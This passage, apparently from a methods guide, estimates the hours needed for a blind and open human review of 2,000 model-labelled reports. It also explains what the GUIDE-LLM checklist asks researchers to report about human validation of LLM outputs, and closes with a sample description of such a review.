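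If a blind label takes three minutes, a second look one minute and an open review two, the whole protocol takes about 74 hours, including labelling by the codebook authors and the adjudicator but not meetings or preparation. Labelling all 2,000 reports blind once would take 100 hours. Because the protocol saves only about 26 hours and leaves 1,100 labels unchecked, a team with enough time might prefer to label everything. The protocol makes more sense for a collection of 20,000 reports, where samples of the same size would give nearly the same precision and a full blind review would take 1,000 hours.

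A team that does not plan to use open review can drop the open arm, the planted items and the reveal. This reduces the work to about 41 hours and still gives an error rate. The deference tests are worth the extra time when reviewers will later see the model's labels in routine work.

### What researchers should report

Readers can't interpret an agreement rate without knowing how the review worked. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) developed *GUIDE-LLM*, a checklist for describing such details, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. They consulted 68 experts on a list of candidate items, revised it, and then had 80 experts vote on each item. The checklist consists of the 14 items that won more than two-thirds of the votes.

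Item E.1 covers human validation. Researchers who complete it describe:

- who the reviewers were, how many took part, and what expertise and instructions they had
- whether they labelled outputs independently or merely approved or edited them afterwards
- whether they reviewed every output, a random sample or deliberately chosen cases
- how they resolved disagreements, and how well they agreed
- whether their feedback served only to validate the outputs or also to refine the prompt.

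The last point would help readers of MIT's pilot, where the same 10 incidents served both purposes. The item also covers independence, but it doesn't explicitly require researchers to report what reviewers saw before they answered. Two reviewers could work independently of each other while both looking at the model's label. Researchers should also report whether reviewers saw the label, the justification, the model's confidence or the source, and when.

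Completing the checklist doesn't make a validation sound. Feuerriegel and colleagues intend it to promote transparency, not to prescribe methods, and a team whose reviewers approved every label on the screen could truthfully tick "Yes" for human validation. The description matters more than the tick. For the protocol above, it could read:

Four practitioners labelled 300 randomly chosen reports before seeing any model output. We locked these labels and calculated agreement from them. The practitioners then saw the model's label and reason, and we report their changes separately. For another 300 random reports, they saw the label and reason from the start. We revised the prompt using 100 other reports, which we excluded from all accuracy estimates. Nobody reviewed 1,100 of the 2,000 labels.
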